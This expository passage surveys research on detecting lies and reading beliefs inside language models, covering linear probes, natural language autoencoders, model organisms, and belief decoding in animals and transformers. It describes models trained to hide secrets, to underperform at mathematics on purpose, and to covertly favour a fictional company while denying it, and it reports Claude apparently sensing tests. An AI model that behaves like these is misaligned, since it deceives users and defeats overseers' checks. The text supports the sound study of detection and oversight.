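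The probes learned from an outside grader, so they may detect what a grader with web search would conclude rather than what Gemma believes. This hardly matters for facts that anyone can look up, but for the diamond it would bring back the problem of the human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude instead of what the AI knows.

A model may also learn to change its internal activity to get a better score from the probe. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by reading the activity of a frozen copy of the original model while the copy processed the new model's text. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding that a probe trained beforehand stays largely reliable even when its score is part of the reward, as long as the training algorithm can't calculate how each change to the model's internal activity would affect that score.

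A different method needs no labels for what a model believes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a Claude model to describe an internal state in words, and another to reconstruct the state from that description. Closer reconstructions earned a higher reward.

This is much like the prize proposal to reward a reporter for helping a second AI, and it has the same weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this objective does not require the text to be readable, or to be related to what the internal state represents. They found they could keep the text readable by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text and adding a penalty to the main training.

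The descriptions are informative but unreliable. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the original text. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training, such descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. A modified training method kept the benefit while limiting the increase in unsupported details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that false details can occur because training rewards a description for distinguishing one internal state from others, which it can do even if it is partly false. In the paper's experiment, the descriptions identified the right state in all 320 comparisons.

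Anthropic has used the method to look for beliefs that its models don't mention. The descriptions indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested in 26% of cases on a standard set of coding problems, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that they can't check such figures directly, because they can't observe the model's beliefs. Instead, they rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic and found that the descriptions mentioned tests less often.

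We would expect this if the descriptions reflected Claude's beliefs. But an internal state also contains much information about the text the model has just read. The copy that writes the descriptions might recover some of that text and conclude on its own that it looks like a test, much as the human simulator draws its own conclusions from the video. To rule this out, researchers would need a model that they had good reason to think believed one thing while saying another. One way to get such a model is to train it to state falsehoods.

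## Models trained to state falsehoods: reading beliefs from internal activity

Testing a lie detector requires statements that are known to be lies. These are hard to get from a language model, because nobody knows in advance which of its false statements it believes. Researchers therefore train models to state particular falsehoods or to keep a secret they were taught. They call these models *model organisms*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed to study disease. A detector that works on them might also work on the disloyal agent, which reports a credence of 0.9 when its actual credence is 0.5.

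### How a probe works

A language model turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, often thousands long, and revises these lists over a series of steps called layers. The lists are the model's internal activity, and a probe takes one or more of them as input, without the prompt. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing to working out from a brain scan whether somebody believes the claim they are thinking about.

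Most probes are linear. If *h* is the list of numbers, the probe multiplies each number by a weight from another list *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

To find the weights, researchers give the model many statements known to be true or false, then adjust *w* and *b* until the output is close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. A simpler method sets *w* to the average activity on true statements minus the average on false ones. If the lists had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) on true statements and (1, 1) on false ones, *w* would be (2, 0). The probe would ignore the second number and classify a statement as true if the first was above 2, the midpoint between the two averages.

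Researchers train a probe for lies in the same way, from examples of lies and honest answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right. The paper also tests its probes on kinds of lie they weren't trained on, since a probe may have learned to recognise only one kind. The usual measure of success is the *AUC*, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen lie than to a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

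### Finding truth without labels

The labels come from people, so a probe could learn to predict what people would conclude, like the human simulator in the vault. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method uses the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. If the probe gives them probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋, training minimises

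$$(p_+ + p_- - 1)^2+\min(p_+,p_-)^2$$

A probe that always outputs 0.5 makes the first term zero but the second 0.25. With outputs of 0.95 and 0.05, the two terms add up to only 0.0025. Researchers still need a few labelled examples to determine which end of the scale means true, because a probe that gets every answer backwards scores as well as one that gets every answer right.

Levinstein and Herrmann objected that many properties besides truth fit this pattern, such as being true and easy to verify, or being something most Westerners believe. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that such methods often find a feature that is prominent in the model's activity but unrelated to truth.

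Training probes on labelled sentences doesn't remove the difficulty. Levinstein and Herrmann also examined probes that other researchers had trained on labelled sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained a negation. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned something that matched the truth only in the original sentences.

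Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) got more encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. For example, when the prompt mentioned Bob, the models had to accept a sum if its first digit was one too high.

They then trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe could learn to predict either. On Bob's prompts, where the two differ, the probes mostly still tracked the correct answer. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between tracking Bob's mistakes and tracking the correct answers. On questions harder than those in its training, it recovered 75% of the gap, raising the AUC from 0.53 to about 0.79, against a ceiling of 0.87.

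Burns and colleagues' label-free method recovered 54% of the gap on the harder questions when it learned from Alice's easy ones. When it learned from all the prompts together, as its inventors intended, it recovered only 15%.

### What would make it a belief

Something a probe finds inside a model can correlate with truth without being a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling it a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

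Accuracy means that what the probe decodes should be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise, the decoded beliefs couldn't help explain why the model does so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence, but reasonableness is much harder to check than truth. Because requiring truth makes it awkward to identify honest mistakes, they propose finding the representation on easy questions first, then using it to look for false beliefs elsewhere.

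Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to be consistent with one another. A probe should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and should also work on combinations of sentences. Uniformity requires the same probe to work across topics. A probe would fail this requirement if the pattern it read as "true" for the locations of cities meant "false" for the sizes of numbers.

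The last standard, use, requires the model's output to depend on the representation. Researchers can test this by changing the internal activity directly and checking whether the output changes. Use seems the most important of the four standards for belief-relative alignment, because the formula concerns the credence an agent acts on. An agent might work out an accurate probability that a patient will tolerate treatment A, and then prescribe from habit. A probe that read out this probability would give a credence that the agent had not acted on.

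### Lying compared with being wrong

Suppose the disloyal agent and the mistaken agent both tell a doctor that a patient has a 0.9 probability of tolerating treatment A. If lying affects an agent's internal activity, that activity should differ between the two even though their words are the same. Nyoma (2026) ran a small version of this comparison in *Rift* with GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

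Nyoma trained one copy of GPT-2 to answer simple factual questions correctly, but to give a wrong answer when the prompt contained a trigger word. A second copy learned only the wrong answers. The first copy is supposed to know better and the second is supposed to be simply wrong. Nyoma then arranged the activity for each prompt in a table, with a row for each token (a word or part of a word), and measured how much of the table its eight strongest patterns leave out:

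$$RR=1-\frac{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_8}{\sum_i\sigma_i}$$

Here the σs are the strengths of the patterns, in descending order. A high value means the activity is hard to summarise, which Nyoma interprets as a conflict between the model's internal knowledge and its output.

| Model | Correct answer | Wrong answer, after learning the right one | Wrong answer, without learning the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
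| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |

Wrong answers alone made almost no difference to the measure, but wrong answers after the trigger doubled it. An investigator would want this contrast, but the trigger also makes the prompt longer, and the measure depends on length. A table can't have more patterns than rows, so a prompt of eight tokens or fewer would score zero whatever the model knew. The questions were short, so even a couple of extra tokens might explain much of the gap.

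Nyoma controlled for length in a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by padding the honest prompts with filler. The padding raised the honest average from 0.160 to 0.179, but lies averaged 0.238, and all 20 lies still scored above the honest answer to the same question. This is fairly good evidence that the measure detects something besides length, but the test compared lies only with correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the measure can distinguish lies from mistakes.

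The better evidence on mistakes comes from two larger models that Nyoma hadn't trained to lie. In Phi-3-mini, lies scored 0.300 on average, ordinary errors 0.198 and honest answers 0.117, and the scores for lies didn't overlap with the others. In Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 0.279, 0.227 and 0.198, in the same order. The models lied after being told to stay in character in a story where the true answer was wrong, so the measure may partly detect storytelling.

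Nyoma also ran a test close to the standard of use. Nyoma computed a direction from the average difference between activity during lies and during honest answers, then added it to honest runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B and subtracted it from dishonest ones. Adding it produced incoherent text or expressions of uncertainty, but no plausible lies. Subtracting it did not restore the truth in any of the eight cases. The model doesn't seem to use this direction to switch between truth and falsehood.

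### Does the liar know better?

Nyoma's comparison assumes that the first copy of GPT-2 knows the right answer when it gives the wrong one, and that the second copy doesn't know it. But the first copy may have simply learned to give a different answer as a reflex when the trigger appears, and the second may well have learned many of these facts before Nyoma retrained it.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that this uncertainty affects the whole field. Testing a detector requires independent proof of what the model believes, which researchers seldom have. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model that lies in response to a trigger could be like either. If it is like the opossum, a detector built to find strategic deception might be right not to flag it.

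Another problem is that a model may say something false as role-play, without meaning to deceive anyone. One popular test casts a model as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions about its ramrod posture and steady voice, so it was probably writing fiction and expected the reader to know that.

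A prompt can also change what a model believes. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. After scenarios like the secret-agent one, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always worked. If Gemini sincerely believed it was Qwen, it wasn't lying when it said so, and a researcher would be wrong to count the claim as a lie that the detector missed.

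According to the paper, relying on the model's written reasoning works reasonably well for now. But if researchers label only the lies that a model spells out in its reasoning, their detector may learn to detect the spelling out rather than the lie. Training a belief into the model doesn't avoid the problem either, because somebody still has to check that the model holds it.

One way to check is to give the model tasks that require the belief. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to give advice suited to a woman, or to a man, while denying that they knew the user's gender. When asked new questions whose correct answers depended on gender, the models did about as well as an ordinary model that had been told the gender.

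In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) applied a harder test of the same kind by measuring how often models acted on the secret in situations unlike their training. The earlier model with a supposedly female user still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. The researchers examined seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were meant to be lying about.

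So they built 13 new models from two Qwen models of 27 billion parameters. Some had a secret belief about the user's gender, some invented academic citations on AI safety, and some did badly on purpose at mathematics in English. Each model wrote about its secret in its private reasoning and denied it in its answer. For example, one model reasoned that the user was female and used feminine endings when translating "I was very pleased" into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender when asked directly. The models with a secret belief about gender that were built on the newer Qwen acted on that belief 78% of the time in new situations.

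Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is circular. Showing that a model organism holds a belief it denies already means detecting a lie, so researchers can only test their detectors on lies that some other method can catch. The tests would miss any model that never revealed its belief anywhere. Agreement between the probes and the evidence of belief is still informative, because that evidence came from translations and private reasoning, while the probes had to detect the lie in the internal activity behind a denial.

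### Prompted lies and trained lies

The results mostly didn't agree. Cooney and colleagues compared lies that models told because a prompt asked for them with the lies of their 13 model organisms. They scored detectors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears.

| Detector | What it reads | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, trained lies |
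|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probe | activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | activity during the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | chances of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

In the last two columns, the answer probe ranked a lie above an honest answer 75% of the time, but its accuracy was close to chance. This can happen when the alarm threshold is in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat replies would trigger an alarm, and denials of a secret evidently differ from ordinary chat. An investigator with some confirmed lies from the same model could move the threshold, but would have little need for the probe.

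The detectors also failed for different reasons. The answer probe still did poorly when the researchers put the gender secret in the prompt of a model that hadn't been trained on it, so the kind of lie caused its failure. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on these prompted secrets, and its score fell only when the secret was trained into the model.

A language model that read the private reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies where the belief was visible in that reasoning, so the test favors any detector that reads the reasoning.

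They distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors could be one tool among several in an audit, from a strong hope, that a detector could support a claim such as "there is at most a 5% chance that this model believes it has a hidden goal". They think current methods are far from achieving the strong hope. To judge an agent by its own beliefs, we'd need a detector that is at least nearly that capable.

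### One kind of lie and another

A probe trained on one kind of lie may fail on another because it learned features specific to the first. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a popular training method in which the model reads the same sentence twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell the two cases apart from the model's activity on the sentence. The sentence stops early, for example at "The blue whale is the", so the probe can't learn whether the statement is true. It may pick up an intention to deceive, or perhaps just the instruction.

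Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes and found that the wording of the instructions explained about 71% of the differences in their performance. The choice of layer and training facts mattered much less. Across ten collections of lies, probes using the standard wording had an average AUC of 0.689, and those using the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each collection raised the average to 0.797.

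That last figure somewhat overstates performance, because the researchers chose each wording after seeing how well it worked on the collection. Experiments with synthetic lies suggest that knowing the kind of lie in advance could give an investigator much of the benefit. On one collection, in which pressure led a model to misstate facts it knew, the standard probe's AUC was 0.374, which is worse than chance, so reversing its scores would have worked better. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUC to 0.697.

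Personas cause similar failures. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested did badly, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers by the same character. Comparing answers by the same character matters because a probe can score perfectly just by recognising conspiracy theorists if they give every false answer in a test and an ordinary assistant gives every true one.

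It isn't obvious what a good probe should do when a model plays a conspiracy theorist. A probe for truth should flag the character's falsehoods, but a probe for lies perhaps should not if the model has taken on the character's beliefs and not just its way of speaking.

### Knowing falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid some of these questions by focusing on *knowing falsehoods*, statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its aim in making them. A knowing falsehood can be true if the model is wrong about the facts. The researchers accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a claim. The conversation may contain clear evidence for the claim, such as the output of a tool the model has just used. The model may state the claim reliably once whatever gave it a reason not to is removed. Or the model may do well on training material that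 it could only have mastered by taking the claim to be true.

The first kind of evidence is by far the easiest to collect, because the conversation alone shows whether any competent model would be knowingly stating a falsehood. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 conversations, nearly all with this kind of evidence, and trained both simple probes and more flexible ones that combine many layers and words. They then tested the probes on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the conversation.

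In one test, the researchers chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then offered it an answer key with a different answer. Sometimes the model switched without mentioning the key. The researchers then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key, supplied both "yes" and "no" as replies, and compared the probe's scores for the two. This is a good question to ask because the key might change what the model believes, so the new answer may be sincere, but the model could still know that it would have answered differently without the key. The best probes were close to perfect on all but the smallest models.

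They also tested seven of the model organisms from Cooney and colleagues, and a new one. Each model denied a goal it had and other goals it didn't have, in much the same words. On five of the eight, the AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997. This is a large improvement on the earlier results, and suggests that the earlier probes failed partly because their training data wasn't varied enough. The comparison still favours the probes, because the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's private reasoning, though the probes didn't see that reasoning.

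A much simpler method did as well as a probe. The researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". The median AUC over the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for their most flexible probe. A model that denies giving a false answer may therefore still assign a slightly higher probability to confessing than it would after a truthful answer.

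The new model organism recommended a fictional company, Bird Labs, when its instructions identified the user as an enterprise customer, and denied doing so. For free-tier users, it behaved like the original model. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers while flagging 2% of honest denials. When a free-tier user asked the same question, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, no more than if they had been honest.

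Suppose that one agent in ten has a hidden goal. If an agent denies having one to an enterprise customer and the probe raises no alarm, the probability that it has the goal falls from 10% to 0.1 × 0.06 / (0.1 × 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.98), or about 0.7%. That would satisfy the strong hope if the probe worked as well on other agents. If the agent makes the same denial to a free-tier user, the probability stays at 10%, and the investigator cannot tell from the result that the test was useless.

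Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users might be said to believe it has no hidden goal. On that view, the probe was correct. But the same network would still recommend Bird Labs to enterprise customers, so the investigator has to question the persona that made the decision.

Lies that nobody planted on purpose are a useful check on this research. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that often state falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, which is evidence that they know the correct answer. It is weaker evidence that they believe that answer when they write a false one, since a model that has learned from some writers who give the correct version and others who give the false one might simply imitate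 both.

Casademunt and colleagues asked the models to judge their own answers as though another model had written them. The judgements were nearly as accurate as an uncensored model's. Probes did about as well for one of the two models tested and worse for the other. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same questions on newer models and reported AUCs of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model, after excluding answers that were neither clearly true nor clearly false.

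### Turning activity into words

A probe can detect only what its trainers thought to look for. An investigator who doesn't know what an agent might be hiding would want to read its thoughts in words. The oldest method of this sort, the *logit lens*, takes the activity from a middle layer and shows which words the model would produce if it stopped there. Other tools split the activity into features and label each one with a description.

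Cywiński and colleagues gave the output of such tools to a smaller model, which had to guess the secret. In ordinary conversations, where the secret affected the answer, the tools made the smaller model's guesses substantially more accurate in most settings. The tools mostly didn't help when applied to a version of the original model that hadn't yet learned the secret, so the improvement came from what that model had learned rather than from the smaller model's guesswork.

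The tools helped less when someone asked the model about the secret directly. A model can refuse to answer without activating its knowledge of the secret, in which case its internal activity may not reveal it. An investigator should therefore examine an agent's activity while it does work that the belief would affect, as well as while it answers questions about the belief.

This may explain an odd result with the model that did badly at mathematics on purpose. Its reasoning mentioned the plan on 94% of new mathematics problems, yet when it denied having the plan, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe got an AUC of only 0.63. They also used an *activation oracle*, a language model that answers questions in words about another model's activity. They concluded that the model probably wasn't thinking about the goal when it denied having it. Once the conversation included an example of the behaviour,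 the AUC rose to 0.93.

A translation of internal activity can also be wrong. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders sometimes add false details, and one of the tools Cywiński and colleagues tried sometimes produced words for both genders, which could mislead the model doing the guessing. An investigator therefore shouldn't treat a translation as proof of what an agent believes. It can still help the investigator decide where to look, and a false lead does little harm if somebody checks it before acting on it.

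### A verdict or a credence

Nearly all of these methods classify a statement, but the formula for belief-relative alignment requires a number. Suppose the disloyal agent tells the doctor that the patient will tolerate treatment A, without giving a probability. Its credence is 0.5, so it believes neither that the statement is true nor that it is false. By Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, the agent hasn't told a knowing falsehood, so even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods wouldn't flag the statement. The agent would tell a knowing falsehood only if it claimed to be confident.

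A probe trained on true and false statements outputs a number between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true given the activity the probe can read. This number may differ from the agent's credence. If the output is 0.5, the agent may be undecided, or it may be quite sure of an answer that the probe can't detect. To distinguish these cases, researchers need problems where they can calculate the intermediate credences the agent ought to have. They could then check whether the probe's output rises and falls with the evidence, and whether the agent's choices follow that output.

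## Hidden-state tasks: testing actions against decoded beliefs

In a hidden-state task, an agent has to act on something it can't see, such as whether a closed box contains food. The task's designers know how the hidden thing behaves, so they can calculate the credence a rational observer would have after each piece of evidence. They can then compare this with the credence they decode from the agent's internal activity, and check whether the agent's actions follow from the decoded credence.

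### Regret by its own beliefs

The most direct test of belief-relative alignment is to decode the agent's credence, work out which action would be best for the principal if that credence were right, and measure how far the agent's choice fell short. If P̂ is the decoded credence and the agent chose *a*\*, the shortfall is

$$R=\max_a\sum_s \hat P(s)\,U_H(a,s)-\sum_s \hat P(s)\,U_H(a^*,s)$$

This is the agent's *regret by its own beliefs*. If an agent has a decoded credence of 0.55 that its patient will tolerate treatment A, then by that credence A is worth 0.55 and treatment B is worth 0.7, so an agent that picks A has a regret of 0.15. The calculation uses neither what actually happens to the patient nor the credence that the evidence supports. The mistaken agent, with its credence of 0.9, therefore has no regret, while the disloyal agent, with 0.5, has a regret of 0.2.

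The verdict depends heavily on the probe's accuracy. If the probe reads 0.2 too low, the agent's real credence is 0.75, A was the right choice, and the regret is zero. If it reads 0.2 too high, the real credence is 0.35 and the regret is 0.35. When a probe can be off by up to 0.2 in either direction, researchers can be sure that choosing A was misaligned only if the reading is below 0.5.

Random errors also make loyal agents look worse than they are, because regret can't be negative. If a loyal agent's credence is 0.75 and the probe's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 31% of readings will fall below 0.7, and the agent will seem to have an average regret of about 0.02. Averaging the readings before calculating regret is safer. If an agent picks A for 100 patients with an average credence of 0.55, its average regret is at least 0.15, however the individual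 credences vary. Even if the errors in single readings have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average will usually be within 0.04 of the truth if the errors are independent, though averaging doesn't correct a probe that always reads low.

Sun and colleagues used the same measure as a training reward, but with reported credences instead of decoded ones. Their model stated a probability, was then given the penalty for each kind of error, and chose an action. It lost reward in proportion to its regret, which was how much worse the action was in expectation than the best one, given the stated probability. The training worked best when that probability was still in the conversation, and less well when the researchers asked for the decision separately. The model seems to have learned mainly to use a probability that was already in the conversation. Sun and colleagues suggest adding probes, which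 could separate errors in reporting a belief from errors in forming it.

### Inferring beliefs from foraging

Neuroscientists have a method for inferring what an animal believes while it looks for food. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assume that the animal acts rationally given its own model of the task, which may be wrong. They search for the model, rewards and penalties that make its actions most likely. Many earlier methods inferred either what an agent wants or how it thinks the world works, and took the other as known.

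In their task, an animal can open either of two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and the colour of each box gives an unreliable hint about whether food is inside. Opening a box and walking between the boxes both take effort.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated animal whose real beliefs they knew. In the first box, food appeared with probability 0.15 per time step if the box was empty, and disappeared with probability 0.05 if it wasn't. An observer who knew these rates, had just emptied the box and ignored the colours would give food a probability of 0.15 after one step, 0.27 after two and 0.37 after three. The simulated animal wrongly assumed rates of 0.2 and 0.1, so it would give 0.20, 0.34 and 0.44.

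Food gives a reward of 1 and opening a box carries a penalty of 0.3. If the animal looked only one step ahead, it would open the box after two steps, while an animal with accurate beliefs would wait for a third. But if the penalty were only 0.25, an animal with accurate beliefs would also open it after two steps. A single early opening could therefore come from a wrong belief or from a low penalty.

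The colours and the walks between boxes help to separate the two explanations. Wu and colleagues used 5,000 time steps to infer beliefs that correlated strongly with the simulated animal's real ones. However, the inferred animal was more optimistic about food, and a higher penalty for opening boxes offset this. When simulated, it behaved almost exactly like the original. This is a mild version of the problem with the loyal and callous agents, whose different beliefs and values produce identical choices.

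The method gets a definite answer only by restricting the possible explanations, for example to those in which the animal updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and its costs stay fixed. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) therefore describes the aim as finding the best interpretable explanation, within an assumed family of tasks, of behaviour as rational.

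*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that uses neural activity to test beliefs inferred from behaviour. Once researchers have inferred an agent's beliefs, they can check whether its neurons encode them, whether the encoded values change as the inferred beliefs do, and whether the encoded values predict its actions. Xaq Pitkow, who helped develop the method, told Medical Xpress (2020) that if the modelled thoughts and the brain's representations of them correspond, researchers can be confident they have captured the relevant computations. In a seminar abstract, he describes a demonstration in which the team trained an artificial neural network on a foraging task, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour, and recovered the neural properties that implemented them.

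Training a probe on what the agent seems to believe, including its mistakes, has an advantage over training it on true and false statements because the probe doesn't simply learn to identify what is true. But if the behavioural analysis has confused what the agent believes with what it is trying to avoid, the probe will learn the wrong target.

### Two monkeys with their own estimates

Shahidi, Franch and colleagues (2024), in *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, ran a related test on real animals. Two monkeys moved freely between two boxes 120 cm apart and pressed a button on either one for food. After each reward, there was a random delay, averaging between 10 and 30 seconds, before the next became available. It then stayed available until the monkey pressed the button. The chance of food therefore rose the longer a monkey waited, reaching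 63% after 10 seconds when the average delay was 10 seconds.

The monkeys couldn't see whether food was available, but they could keep track of how long they had waited and how much of their recent food had come from each box. The researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex, decoded both quantities from the activity just before each press, and compared the decoded values with the true ones.

The decoded values predicted whether the monkey would switch boxes and how long it would wait before the next press better than the true values did, though the true values better predicted whether it would get food. We would expect this pattern if the decoded values were the monkey's own estimates, including its errors. This is good evidence that a probe can recover something closer to a belief than to the facts.

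But the activity may also have contained an early plan to switch boxes. The monkeys' head, arm and eye movements before a press were no different whether or not they then switched, which makes movement an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out planning. The researchers also recorded the neurons' activity but did not alter it. They tested whether the decoded values predicted the monkeys' choices, which is a weaker test than whether those choices were the best ones given the decoded values.

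### Probabilities inside a transformer

Language models are usually transformers, a type of neural network. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for credences in small transformers trained to predict sequences of symbols.

Their simplest example is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Suppose an observer starts watching partway through and sees a 1. A 1 is certain at the second position of the cycle and has an even chance at the third, so the observer should think it was the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the random digit with probability 1/3. If the next digit is also a 1, the observer can be sure the first 1 was the fixed one, because a 0 always follows the random digit.

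Shai and colleagues experimented with more complicated processes that had three to five hidden states. They calculated an ideal observer's probabilities after every sequence, then fitted a linear formula that converted the network's activity into those probabilities. A formula fitted on 20% of the sequences also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the probabilities among the sequences, they could no longer fit a useful formula.

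In one of the processes, two random binary digits are followed by a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. An observer can have quite different beliefs about the position in this cycle and still make the same prediction about the next digit. The transformer's activity distinguished between those beliefs. Differences between the ideal observer's beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the distances between decoded beliefs, while differences in next-digit predictions explained only 31%. No single layer contained the full set of beliefs, so the researchers had to read all the layers together.

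These results suggest that a probe can read intermediate probabilities as well as verdicts of true or false. But the networks were tiny and only predicted symbols, and Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the networks use these representations to update their predictions. They also fitted their probe to an ideal observer's credences, so a similar probe applied to an agent that reasons badly might give the credence the agent should have had. The mistaken agent would then seem to have a credence of 0.5 and a regret of 0.2, just like the disloyal one.

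### Editing a belief

A probe may find information that the model never uses, so researchers also edit the information and watch what the model does.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this in *Emergent World Representations* with Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. They trained a transformer on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Their best probe, which decoded the board from the model's activity, got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for a probe on an untrained network.

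They then altered the model's activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was evidently using the board that the probe had found.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to decode and edit the model's representation of the board. Earlier linear probes had sorted squares into black, white and empty with an accuracy of only about 75%. When Nanda and colleagues sorted them into "mine", "yours" and empty, relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99.6%. The earlier probes had missed this information because they sorted discs by colour. Nanda and colleagues could then flip a disc in the model's representation by adding a single direction to its activity. Compared with the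 legal moves on the altered board, the model's predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors without the edit and 0.1 with it.

A model that uses a belief to choose actions may also be able to choose them without it. Late in the game, the Othello model often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than it computed the full board, perhaps by a shortcut. Editing its representation of the board still changed its predictions at this stage.

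The model learned to make legal moves rather than good ones, so its regret can't be measured usefully. But the same technique could in principle distinguish the loyal agent from the callous one, whose ordinary choices are identical. Researchers would set both agents' credences to the same number, so that the agents differed only in their values.

| Agent | Its own credence | Picks A when its edited credence is above |
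|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Callous | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Disloyal, with a fee worth 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Prescribes A from habit | any | always picks A |

The callous agent values A at 1.8*p* and B at 1.26*p* + 0.14(1 − *p*). These values are equal when *p* is about 0.21. The fee makes A worth *p* + 0.4 to the disloyal agent, so it prefers A to B when *p* is above 0.3.

Researchers would need to know that an edit labelled 0.5 gives the agent a credence of 0.5. They would also need the agent to keep working normally afterwards, which it may not do if the edit pushes its activity into a state that never occurs naturally. If the edit changes nothing, that alone doesn't show that the agent acts from habit, because the edit may have missed the part of the agent that holds the belief it acts on.

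### Beliefs, decisions and bad guesses

A probe meant to detect a belief can also detect a decision instead. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write several lines before answering. At each step, they calculated how likely the model would be to say yes or no if it had to answer then. Its preference settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the answer, and they could read this preference from its activity.

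The preference matched the answer the model eventually gave, even when that answer was wrong. When Zhang and colleagues altered the activity, they could shift the preference but not reliably change the written answer, so reading the preference accurately did not let them control what the model did.

If researchers mistook such a signal for a credence, a disloyal agent would pass the regret test. Having decided on treatment A, it would appear confident that its patient could tolerate A, so its measured regret would be zero. Researchers can detect this error by changing the stakes. If B's value rises from 0.7 to 0.95, a loyal agent with a credence of 0.9 should switch to B, but its credence should stay at 0.9. If the probe's reading falls when the agent switches, the probe has been measuring the agent's decision instead of its credence.

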